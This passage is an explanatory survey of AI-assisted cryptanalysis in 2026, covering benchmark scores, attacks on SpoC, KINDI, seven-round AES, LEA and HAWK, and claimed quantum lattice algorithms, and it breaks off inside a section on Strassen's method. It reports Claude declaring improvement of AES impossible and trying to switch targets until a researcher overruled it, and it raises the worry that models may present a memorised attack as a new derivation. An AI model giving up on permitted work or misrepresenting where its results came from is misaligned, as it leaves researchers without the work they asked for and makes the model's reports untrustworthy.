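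The script either wins or doesn't, so no person or AI model has to judge whether an argument is convincing. But the checker can't score an attack that is too slow to run. All the published attacks that define the challenge set are too slow, so the benchmark can't measure whether an AI system has improved one of them on paper.

### Scores and new attacks

Fluri and colleagues gave five models two hours and two attempts for each task. They then gave the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, sixteen hours. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

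| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 85.7 | 95.9 |
| Tier 2, easy | 14.3 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 |
| Tier 2, medium | 9.3 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 23.6 | 30.7 |
| Tier 2, hard | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 22.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 4.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 8.9 | 15.6 |

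Older models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 designs in Tier 1, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 broke none. The scores may understate what AI systems could do in July 2026, because safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests. Three of the paper's eight authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first. However, the results were checked automatically, which leaves little room for favouritism.

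The full-strength scores overstate how many designs were weak. In the two-hour runs, the five models together broke 14 designs at full strength. Ten of these breaks relied on mistakes in the sample code, such as a pointer error that made a hash function skip parts of the message, and two relied on gaps in the written specifications. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself, and neither flaw seems to have been published before.

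SpoC, an entry in NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers, encrypts messages and detects tampering. It loads the key into an internal state and scrambles that state with a public, reversible procedure. But the 128-bit version skips the first scrambling if the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker can request encryptions of one empty message and one single-block message, work out the whole internal state from the two results, and run the scrambling backwards to get the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 each found this attack.

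KINDI is a method for agreeing on a secret key. Many such methods guard against altered messages by re-encrypting the decrypted result and comparing it with the message received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on their published proof that only one encrypted message could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that the proof was wrong. Small changes to an encrypted message can leave the decrypted result the same, and an attacker can recover the secret key by observing which changes do so.

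The attack on SpoC is a clear example of a shortcut that people had missed, because it used two queries instead of a search through 2^128 keys. Previous public attacks worked only on weakened or smaller versions of the cipher. The new attack exploited a flaw in how SpoC used its scrambling procedure, but it did not break the procedure itself.

Extra time mostly helped Mythos 5 finish attacks it had already begun. With sixteen hours instead of two, it solved 57 more versions of Tier 2 designs, and the two-hour run had already found the weakness in about 49 of them. It also broke SIKE after 8.9 hours by implementing the attack published in 2022. Most of the additional successes against full-strength designs again came from mistakes in sample code.

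Some attacks on weakened versions succeeded only because weakening the design had accidentally damaged it in an unrelated way, for example by making a hash function ignore the end of the message. Each model had eight or nine successes of this kind. Mythos 5 broke the hardest weakened versions of about eight designs with real attacks, and each of the other models did so for about one.

### Recalling an attack or working it out

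Every attack in Tier 1 is public, so a model may have read about it in training. The rules forbade agents to search for the design or its attacks, and an audit of their logs found no such searches, but an audit of logs can't detect what a model has memorised. In one log, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks on a cipher called TRIAD were known but that it "must work from first principles". Under an instruction like that, a remembered attack can look like a new derivation.

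To get around this problem, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Cryptographers published an efficient attack on its core function in May 2026, after the models' disclosed training cutoffs. The attack recovers a secret from the function's outputs under different public settings. The task is harder with fewer settings, and the published method needs only 11.

Four of six models recovered the secret in at least one test with 25 or more settings, but none succeeded with 15 or 11. None reinvented the published method, and all the successful attacks used simpler algebra. Two models combined pairs of equations in a way the published attack does not, which reduced the number of settings needed to about 24. The models therefore probably worked out these attacks themselves, though they fell well short of the human result. AIMer is only one scheme, but SpoC and KINDI support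 the same conclusion, because there seems to have been no published attack on either flaw for the models to recall.

### Anthropic's attack on seven rounds of AES

The best-known AI result on a symmetric cipher came from outside CryptanalysisBench. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) announced that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had improved an attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds. It also described an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme.

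The AES attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which uses memory to save time. Suppose someone encrypts a block twice, with two different 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 2^40 trials, or about a trillion. An attacker who knows the block before and after encryption can instead encrypt the original with each of the million possible first keys and store the results in a table. They then decrypt the final block with each possible second key and look for the result in the table. A match reveals both keys after about two million operations, but the table needs a million entries.

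AES is harder to split because all its rounds use material from a single key. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean published an attack that builds its table for the four middle rounds. It uses groups of 256 blocks that differ in only one byte when they enter those rounds, with that byte taking every possible value. Recording one output byte for each block gives a list of 256 values. Four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2^2048 possible lists, and for suitably chosen blocks a table of about 2^88 entries is enough to hold the lists that can occur.

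The attacker then guesses the bytes of key material needed to undo the first round and the last two, and looks up the resulting list in the table. A correct guess gives a list that is in the table, and a wrong guess almost never does. As part of this guessing, the 2013 attack had to try all 256 values of a single byte near the end of the cipher. Mythos Preview found a method, which it called the Möbius Bridge, to compute a fingerprint of the list that doesn't depend on this byte, so one lookup can replace 256.

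The fingerprint works because the S-box has a simple mathematical structure. It takes the reciprocal of each byte in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a much simpler transformation. If d is a value on the table's side and g is the corresponding value on the attacker's side, the two are related by

g = s² · d⁻¹ ⊕ s

where s is an unknown byte, the same for the whole list, and ⊕ is addition in that number system. The unknown byte therefore multiplies every reciprocal by one number and adds another. Ordinary numbers show how to cancel both effects. Multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and then adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17. The gaps grow from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, but the second gap is still twice the first. A fingerprint built from ratios of differences stays the same in AES too, although it must also ignore the order of the values, because the attacker doesn't know it.

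Avoiding a 256-way guess saves time, but the overall speedup also depends on how long the fingerprint takes to compute. The obvious method is slow enough to cancel the whole gain. Mythos Preview found faster methods, which cut the estimated running time from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts, making the attack roughly 200 to 800 times faster.

But the attacker must still get the key's owner to encrypt about 2^105 chosen blocks. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Handling this data takes more work than the computation did even before the improvement, so Nasr and Carlini concede that the overall complexity of this version has not improved. They also describe a version that balances data, time and memory, in which the largest of the three falls from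 2^99 to 2^96.3. That reduction, by a factor of about 6.5, is a fairer measure of the progress than 800.

### The search and the checking

The search cost about $100,000 and produced a billion tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word). The first runs ended with Claude writing that it was impossible to improve the attacks on AES. In one message it called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". An Anthropic researcher replied that the models assumed they would fail and needed a lot of prompting, and Claude then rewrote the software that directed its search. This led to some new ideas about six-round AES, and the researcher then asked for an attack on seven rounds.

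Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages, and in each one turned down easier work or a different target. The Möbius Bridge appeared at the end of that period, and Claude spent a few more days refining it. Anthropic (2026) also published a rewritten record of the discovery, which keeps every action but summarises the programs and their output, so outsiders can't use it to check every detail.

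Anthropic calls the discovery almost entirely autonomous. This seems fair for the mathematics, but a person chose the problem and overruled the model when it tried to change the target. The model's early refusals were based on the inference that decades of human effort had left nothing to find. Kolmogorov reasoned in much the same way about multiplication, and the inference was wrong for seven rounds of AES.

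Finding the attack took about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not experts in cryptography and spent several hundred hours learning the subject, checking the claims and writing the paper. Nobody can run the attack itself, so they tested its parts:

- On a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, they ran the whole attack and recovered all eight keys that they tried.
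- On real seven-round AES, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys. But they supplied the one table entry that should match, and used the key to find suitable blocks, because no computer could do either honestly.
- For one key, they tried all 2^32 guesses of four key bytes, and only the correct guess produced the right fingerprint.
- They proved in Lean that false matches are very rare if wrong guesses behave like random data.

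Together these tests make a basic error in the fingerprint unlikely. The claimed speed is less certain, because it depends on counting table lookups and ignoring some other operations.

Work outside Anthropic also provides some support. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, a preprint by four academic cryptographers (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), appeared on a public archive the day after the announcement. It uses the same reciprocal in the S-box to reduce the time and memory that the 2013 attack needs. The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the two groups worked independently. If they did, human experts were about to find a similar improvement anyway.

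Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found the AES result much less interesting than the HAWK result. He called it a modest constant-factor improvement on the 2013 attack and doubted that the gain would remain if someone worked out every detail. He still regarded it as real progress in technique, of the kind cryptographers value. Overall, he thought AI systems could now combine and extend known attacks impressively but had not reached superintelligent code-breaking.

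Green also thought that checking had become the bottleneck. AI models can produce correct new results, but they are even better at producing results that only look correct. An attack that can be run is easy to check by testing whether it recovers keys, but a claimed speed-up of an attack that can't be run needs either a long expert review or a formal proof. Even with a formal proof, an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. This would remain a problem with a much more capable AI system, unless it could also produce proofs or demonstrations that people could check quickly.

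### Preliminary results on LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also announced early results on two other ciphers, which are easier to check because the attacks can be run to completion. The Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA) is an international standard for devices with little power, and no attack has broken its 24-round version. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 units of work. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts and takes less than an hour on a modern desktop computer.

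If this result is right, the attack needs about 2^68 times less data, which makes it easy to run when it was previously far beyond any computer. But Anthropic had not published the full method, and its researchers were still working out exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and whether it extends to 14 rounds.

The other result is a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, a finalist in the competition that selected AES. Published attacks on this version needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Mythos Preview also made gains of less than tenfold on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1.

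The LEA result is far larger than the one on AES, perhaps because cryptographers have studied LEA much less. Anthropic expects AI systems to soon find weaknesses in other ciphers that have received little scrutiny. Even so, the attack on LEA leaves 11 rounds unbroken, and the attack on Serpent leaves 26.

### Why symmetric ciphers may hold

Green expects symmetric ciphers to withstand much more mathematical effort than public-key systems because their designers are free to make them messy. Designers can use almost any sequence of steps that is quick to carry out and hard to undo without the key, since someone with the key only has to run the steps backwards. Public-key encryption depends on rare mathematical structures, which gives its designers much less freedom. Green allows that AI systems might eventually make progress with entirely new techniques, but they could also help design stronger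 ciphers.

The AES attack supports his argument but also shows its limits. The S-box is one of the tidiest parts of AES, because its designers wanted provable resistance to a standard kind of attack, and Mythos Preview used this tidiness to attack the cipher. But the method removes only one guess. Nasr and Carlini explain that every other unknown byte passes through the step that mixes bytes in groups of four, which destroys the simple relation the fingerprint needs.

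The security expert Bruce Schneier gives a different reason in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026). Adding one bit to a key makes very little extra work for the user but doubles the attacker's work. Longer keys defend strongly against exhaustive search, but not against every structural flaw. For example, a longer key alone would not have protected SpoC, because the attack read the key directly from the internal state.

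Extra rounds give users a similar advantage against many structural attacks. Going from six rounds of AES to seven adds about a sixth to the work of encryption, but raises the number of steps in the best known attack from about 2^40 to nearly 2^100. The full AES-128 has ten rounds, and AES-256, the version with the longest key, has 14. If AI systems made further progress against AES-128, designers could add rounds with little extra computation, although replacing ciphers already built into hardware can take years.

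Schneier also wrote in June 2026 that AI "isn't advancing cryptography". The benchmark and the AES attack appeared eight weeks later. In *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, Schneier (2026) then described the results as early but definitely worth watching.

The full ten-round cipher is still far from being broken. Reducing the best attack on it from 2^126 steps to a feasible 2^80 would require a 2^46-fold speedup, or almost five successive 800-fold improvements. The Möbius Bridge provides none of these, because it speeds up an attack on seven rounds that nobody knows how to extend to eight rounds of AES-128.

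The case for AES's security is therefore that many attempts to break it have failed and that its design makes success unlikely. Nobody has proved that breaking it must take close to 2^126 steps. A general proof that such ciphers stay secure as their keys grow would also prove that P differs from NP. A superintelligence might find a completely different approach, and the attack on 13 rounds of LEA suggests how suddenly the computation needed can fall when someone does.

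## Lattice problems: the HAWK signature scheme and the post-quantum standards

Public-key encryption needs more mathematical structure than AES. Most schemes meant to replace RSA before quantum computers can break it get this structure from lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST published two lattice-based standards in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

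Anthropic's models found two shortcuts for lattice problems in 2026. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, so much that its designers withdrew it. The other is a quantum algorithm that beats earlier methods only at problem sizes that are not used in practice.

### Short vectors

Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of a lattice in the plane built from two vectors, [3, 2] and [1, 4], called a basis. The lattice's points are all those reachable from the origin by adding and subtracting copies of these vectors. Subtracting [1, 4] from [3, 2] gives [2, −2], which is about 2.8 units long, and no nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter.

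Every lattice like this has infinitely many bases. The vectors [31, 4] and [13, 2] produce the same points, but they are long and nearly parallel, and the short vector is not obvious from them. In two dimensions, a method similar to Euclid's algorithm finds the short vector quickly. Subtracting [13, 2] twice from [31, 4] leaves [5, 0], and subtracting [5, 0] three times from [13, 2] leaves [−2, 2], which is the short vector pointing the other way.

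A 500-dimensional lattice has 500 basis vectors, and subtracting one from another may shorten it in some directions while lengthening it in others. Even if the short vector used each basis vector at most once, added or subtracted, there would be 3^500 combinations to consider, or about 10^238. As with the Ramsey numbers, the number of combinations doesn't show that the problem is hard, and there are better methods than checking them all. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, runs in polynomial time and always finds a vector within a known factor of the shortest length, but that factor grows exponentially with the dimension. The fastest known methods for finding the shortest vector take roughly 2^(0.292n) steps in n dimensions on an ordinary computer, so the work doubles with every three or four added dimensions.

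Finding the closest lattice point to a given target is NP-hard, and in 2026 an AI system apparently proved that even approximating it to within a polynomial factor is hard. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (Aaronson 2026) lists this among ten open problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved. The result doesn't settle whether lattice encryption is safe, because an attacker could break it with much rougher approximations. Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that once the permitted error exceeds a factor of about √n, the problem cannot be NP-hard in the usual sense unless NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

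### Learning with errors

Support for lattice encryption comes mainly from another 2005 theorem by Regev. It concerns learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong.

For example, suppose the secrets are x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by 17. Then 2x + 7y is 7 and 5x + 3y is 13. Someone publishes these values with small errors, as 8 and 12. An attacker who ignores the errors and solves the two equations by school algebra gets x = 5 and y = 7, both wrong. With two unknowns, the attacker can try all 289 pairs against a few more equations, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 unknowns, which is far too many to try every combination.

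Regev proved that an efficient method for solving typical LWE problems would yield an efficient quantum method for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. RSA has no comparable proof. But Regev's theorem is asymptotic, and its reduction is too loose to guarantee the security of any particular key size. The security argument also assumes that these lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, which nobody has proved.

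### What structure adds

In plain LWE, 512 equations with 512 unknowns have 262,144 coefficients. ML-KEM uses a variant called Module-LWE, which arranges the coefficients in blocks so that one row of 256 numbers determines a whole block. Each later row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. For example, [1, 2, 3, 4] would be followed by [−4, 1, 2, 3]. The smallest version of ML-KEM has two blocks across and two down, so it needs only 1,024 independent coefficients.

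*A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) says this structure cuts key sizes by an order of magnitude. In a table from the NTRU Prime Risk-Management Team (2021), Frodo-640, which uses plain LWE, needs 19,336 bytes for a public key and an encrypted message. Kyber-1024, which became the largest version of ML-KEM, needs 3,136 bytes and has higher estimated security. The saving matters because lattice schemes still exchange much more data than elliptic-curve schemes. According to Patton and Schwabe's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025), agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic-curve scheme.

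The repeated rows might also help an attacker. In a structured lattice, shifting any short vector gives another of the same length, so with blocks of 256 every short vector comes with 255 others. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes Kyber's designers as replying that the best known attacks don't use this structure. Their reply applied only to attacks known at the time, and the blog's author considers the structure a serious risk. The NTRU Prime team, whose scheme competed with Kyber, also listed structured lattices among the risks that no theorem rules out.

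Versions of Regev's theorem exist for structured lattices. But as *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains, they derive the hardness of Ring-LWE (which has a single block) and Module-LWE from the hardness of problems on lattices with the same kind of structure. If that structure made the problems easy on all such lattices, the theorems would still be true, but they would give no assurance that Ring-LWE or Module-LWE is hard.

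### The symmetry in HAWK

HAWK depends on a newer problem. It hides the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, whose shortest vectors are single steps along an axis. The public key gives the lengths of a set of basis vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions relative to the axes. Anyone who finds the axes can forge signatures.

A two-dimensional version would be easy to break. Suppose the secret basis vectors are a = [3, 2] and b = [4, 3]. The public key would consist of their squared lengths, 13 and 25, and the number 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18, which encodes the angle between them. From these three numbers, an attacker can calculate that 3a − 2b has a squared length of 9 × 13 + 4 × 25 − 12 × 18 = 1, so it must be a single step along an axis. HAWK-512, the smaller of the two sizes that HAWK's designers proposed for real use, hides a grid with 1,024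 dimensions.

Anthropic announced in July 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. A symmetry, or automorphism, is a way of moving a lattice exactly onto itself. For example, swapping the two axes of a square grid moves the grid onto itself and leaves every point on the diagonal in place. Someone who knew this symmetry could find the diagonal and then search along that line instead of across the whole plane. Earlier research had proved that a suitable symmetry would allow an attack on HAWK, but had left open whether an attacker could find one.

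According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the attack uses a Galois symmetry of HAWK's number system, a rearrangement that keeps every sum and product correct, as swapping i and −i does in the complex numbers. An attacker still has to search for short vectors, but in fewer dimensions. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that, according to HAWK's team, the attack roughly halves the necessary block size, the number of dimensions a program must search at once.

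### The search and the human role

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the main idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until both accepted the attack.

The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic describes the researcher's input as mostly project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. A person chose the target, as with AES, but the mathematics seems to have come from the model.

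The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES result because people can run it. Anthropic released code that recovers keys for HAWK-256, a small version that HAWK's designers had published as a challenge. The code recovered working signing keys for two of the challenge's public keys within a few hours on one server. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026), it can also generate fresh keys and attack those, so sceptics don't have to trust examples that Anthropic selected. Anthropic had consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. After the announcement, the designers withdrew the scheme from NIST's competition.

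### Why "half the key strength" is misleading

Anthropic wrote that the attack effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. Its own estimates don't quite fit this description.

| Version | Work before | Work after | If the exponent had halved | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge only) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 2^32 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 2^75 | 4 trillion times |
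| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 2^144 | 8 × 10^31 times |

The difference matters most for HAWK-512. The thousand supercomputers imagined earlier, which together perform 10^21 operations a second, would finish 2^75 operations in 38 seconds but would need about 10,000 years for 2^108.

The attack roughly halves the block size, and with it the rate at which the exponent of the work grows as keys get longer. Going from HAWK-512 to HAWK-1024 used to add 138 to the exponent and now adds 74. But the total also includes work that does not shrink in proportion. If the exponent grows steadily with key size, the figures imply a fixed part of about 12 for the old attack and 34 for the new one. The HAWK-256 figures aren't directly comparable, because they estimate the work of recovering a key, whereas the figures for the larger versions count elementary logic operations, or gates.

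The attack is a concrete shortcut, since it does in hours what previously seemed to take 2^64 units of work. Its running time is still exponential, so longer keys defeat it. Even after the attack, HAWK-1024 is harder to break than HAWK-512 was believed to be. Doubling the key size would have restored the promised security, but it would also have weakened HAWK's main attraction, which was that it was smaller and faster than its rivals.

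### Why reviewers had missed it

HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review over two years. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), Matthew Green writes that the attack extends well-known tools and applies them more thoroughly than anyone had before, but uses no fundamentally new mathematics. He finds this more worrying than a brilliant new idea would have been, because AI systems are well suited to such thorough work and many other schemes may have similar gaps.

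Green adds that too few people have studied even the older public-key problems for anyone to be sure that no good attacks remain. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* provides some evidence for his view, reporting that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. Two AI-assisted attacks on one scheme in the same summer suggest that the reviewers had left many possible attacks unexplored.

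Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, concludes more optimistically that NIST's process worked, since the flaw came to light before anyone relied on the scheme. He was writing for Entrust, which sells security products, but the point is fair. The flaw is weak evidence about lattice schemes in general, however. The attack does not carry over to ML-KEM, ML-DSA or Falcon, a related signature scheme that NIST is standardising, because they all depend on different problems from HAWK's.

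### Quantum attacks that failed

An attack on ML-KEM itself would matter far more, and researchers have announced several. In April 2024, Chen claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* to have a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some forms of LWE. By Regev's theorem, the algorithm would have estimated the length of the shortest vector in any n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^4.5. Although that is an error of about a trillionfold in 500 dimensions, ignoring constants, Aaronson pointed out in *That IACR preprint* that the best factor anyone had previously reached in polynomial time was exponential in n, and that breaking the main lattice schemes would have taken only a further polynomial improvement.

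On NIST's public forum, where D P (2024) had opened a thread under the paper's title, cryptographers immediately tried the standards' numbers in Chen's formulas. The algorithm needed a modulus (17 in the example above) larger than roughly the square of the problem's size. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, and the square of 512 is 262,144, so the algorithm would not have applied to ML-KEM. One participant, Divesh Aggarwal, thought such calculations premature until somebody had checked the proof. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in it eight days after the paper appeared, and according to a message of 20 April in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Chen did not know how to fix it.

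In May 2026 Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University claimed to have broken ML-KEM, Falcon, HAWK and several other schemes by extending an older quantum attack. Thomas Espitau, a co-author of a paper Luo cited, objected that the method produces a single element of the number system, while the problem requires a short vector of several elements. He also said that the cited paper does not contain a result Luo attributed to it.

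A more serious claim came from Daniel Simon, whose 1994 quantum algorithm inspired Shor's. In a draft dated 31 July 2026, he described a polynomial-time method for the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, an attacker receives many quantum states and must find a secret number s. Each state combines two numbers, x and x + s, where x is random and s is always the same. Measuring a state reveals only one of its two numbers, which gives no information about s, so a successful method must first make many states interfere with each other. Regev had shown that an efficient solution to this problem would also solve the lattice problems that lattice-based encryption relies on.

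Simon's method repeatedly simplifies the states by discarding part of each state's label. About two weeks later, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved that discarding more than a very small part removes all usable information about the secret. Their proof implies that the algorithm is either wrong or needs at least about 2^(n/9) steps. They also released the proof in a form that Lean can check. Simon's draft had thanked Ragavan for help with its consequences for lattices. Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing encryption, also treats the claim as refuted. The refutation applies only to Simon's method and does not show that the dihedral coset problem is hard.

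AI systems have made some progress on related problems. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves one of them in much less than exponential time, provided that the modulus has only small prime factors. Its author credits the main result to ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, which found it in a conversation in July 2026, and reports verifying and simplifying the algorithm afterwards. The algorithm isn't an attack on standard LWE, because it needs far more quantum states than known methods can extract from an LWE problem. An attacker would need either an algorithm that uses fewer states or a way to extract more of them.

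### Anthropic's quantum algorithm

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, ending the rumour about RSA-2048. An unreleased research version of Claude had found the results. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, including variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Unlike Chen and Simon, Anthropic had outsiders examine the work before publication. On 16 November it showed the results to several cryptographers who later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published an initial assessment on the same day as the papers.

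IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* describes that assessment in detail. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than any exponential. The size of a structured lattice depends on its degree n, which is the length of the row that determines each block, and its rank k, which is roughly the number of blocks along each side. The running time is quasi-polynomial only when the lattice grows through an increase in n.

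ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get more security by raising the rank k, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM. Increasing the rank makes a lattice larger without making its blocks more regular, and a lattice with blocks of size 1 and a rank in the hundreds would have no special structure. The new algorithm therefore shows that designers who raised n instead would have gained much less protection against quantum computers than they expected, but it doesn't show that the standards' security grows slowly as users move to larger versions.

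### Why it loses at real sizes

For the smallest versions of the standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the review group judged that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would be far too few for the attack to succeed. Kyber's designers had estimated that the best attack then known on its smallest version would take about 2^151 operations, which is already far out of reach. Even trying every possible value of ML-KEM's 256-bit shared key would take less work than the new attack, at 2^256 attempts.

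NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits the attack would need and compares it with the number of atoms in the universe. The group's figure is the number of operations, which differs from the number of quantum bits because a computer can perform many operations on the same quantum bits.

A method can be much faster in theory but much slower in practice. Suppose, for example, that an old method takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4), which is quasi-polynomial.

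| n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^4,096 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^10,000 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^65,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 | 2^160,000 |

The new method becomes as fast as the other at n = 65,536 and is far faster at larger n, but at those sizes neither could ever finish. The review group called the scale of Anthropic's attack "galactic", the word Lipton and Regan use for algorithms of this kind.

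So the result is an asymptotic shortcut with no present use, though that could change. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic says it tested whether the method could be extended to threaten widely used schemes and found that it could not. The review group expects improvements soon but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. A reduction from above 2^1000 to 2^200 would be a major theoretical advance, but the method would still be worse than existing attacks on ML-KEM-512.

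The group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks build on OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so they depend on that proof being correct.

### How far people can trust the result

Nobody can run this algorithm even on a small challenge, which was possible with the attack on HAWK. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, who finds such results hard to verify because the machines needed to test them don't exist.

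Anthropic therefore relied on formal proof. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the release includes Lean versions of the main claims, and Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* adds that AI helped write the code. A proof that Lean accepts is very unlikely to contain a gap like the one in Chen's paper. The cryptographers who saw the drafts had two weeks to look for a mismatch between the formal statements and the intended problems. One of the researchers who spoke to NPR called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter". The formal proof and the review are much better support than the earlier claims had, although two weeks is a short time to check a new quantum algorithm.

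### Confidence in unstructured lattices

Anthropic says the main result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Its models found no new classical or quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The review group agrees that some of the findings strengthen the theory behind them.

MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says the papers show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and that they refine estimates of how well existing methods work. Both kinds of result can increase confidence that a problem is hard. If a fast method for problem A would also give a fast method for problem B, then decades of failure to solve B quickly are evidence that A is hard too. Better estimates reduce the chance that a known method works much better on real keys than calculated.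 Neither kind of result proves a lower bound, so a completely new method could still succeed.

The same evidence doesn't justify abandoning the standards. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the group's warning that delay "would prolong reliance on existing systems" that take far fewer quantum resources to break. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable and still wants organisations to finish replacing their older systems by 2035.

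The review group recommends using the highest security level that an application can support, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break all of them. It also wants NIST to standardise a wider variety of public-key systems, even if some are less efficient. Signatures can avoid lattices, because schemes built only from hash functions are already standard. Systems that compute on encrypted data have fewer options. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told The Block's readers that researchers "desperately need" other foundations for these systems, at least as a backup.

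The group asked the AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort each attempt had taken. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that attacks by the best AI models are the only thing that would make people trust cryptography more. A failed attack can add to that trust only if outsiders know how much effort went into it. A report of Claude's first failed runs on AES, for example, would have looked like evidence that the known attacks were the best available.

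## Matrix multiplication: machine search for faster algorithms

A simple shortcut can stay hidden for a long time. People multiplied matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) in essentially the same way until 1969, when Volker Strassen found a faster method that fits on a postcard. AI systems have since found further improvements. In 2026 they produced a much better method for enormous matrices, then a claimed proof that no method's number of steps can grow more slowly as matrices get larger.

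### Seven multiplications instead of eight

Suppose one 2×2 matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). Computing it this way takes eight multiplications and four additions.

According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight multiplications were necessary, and discovered that seven are enough:

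- m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- m₂ = (c + d)e
- m₃ = a(f − h)
- m₄ = d(g − e)
- m₅ = (a + b)h
- m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

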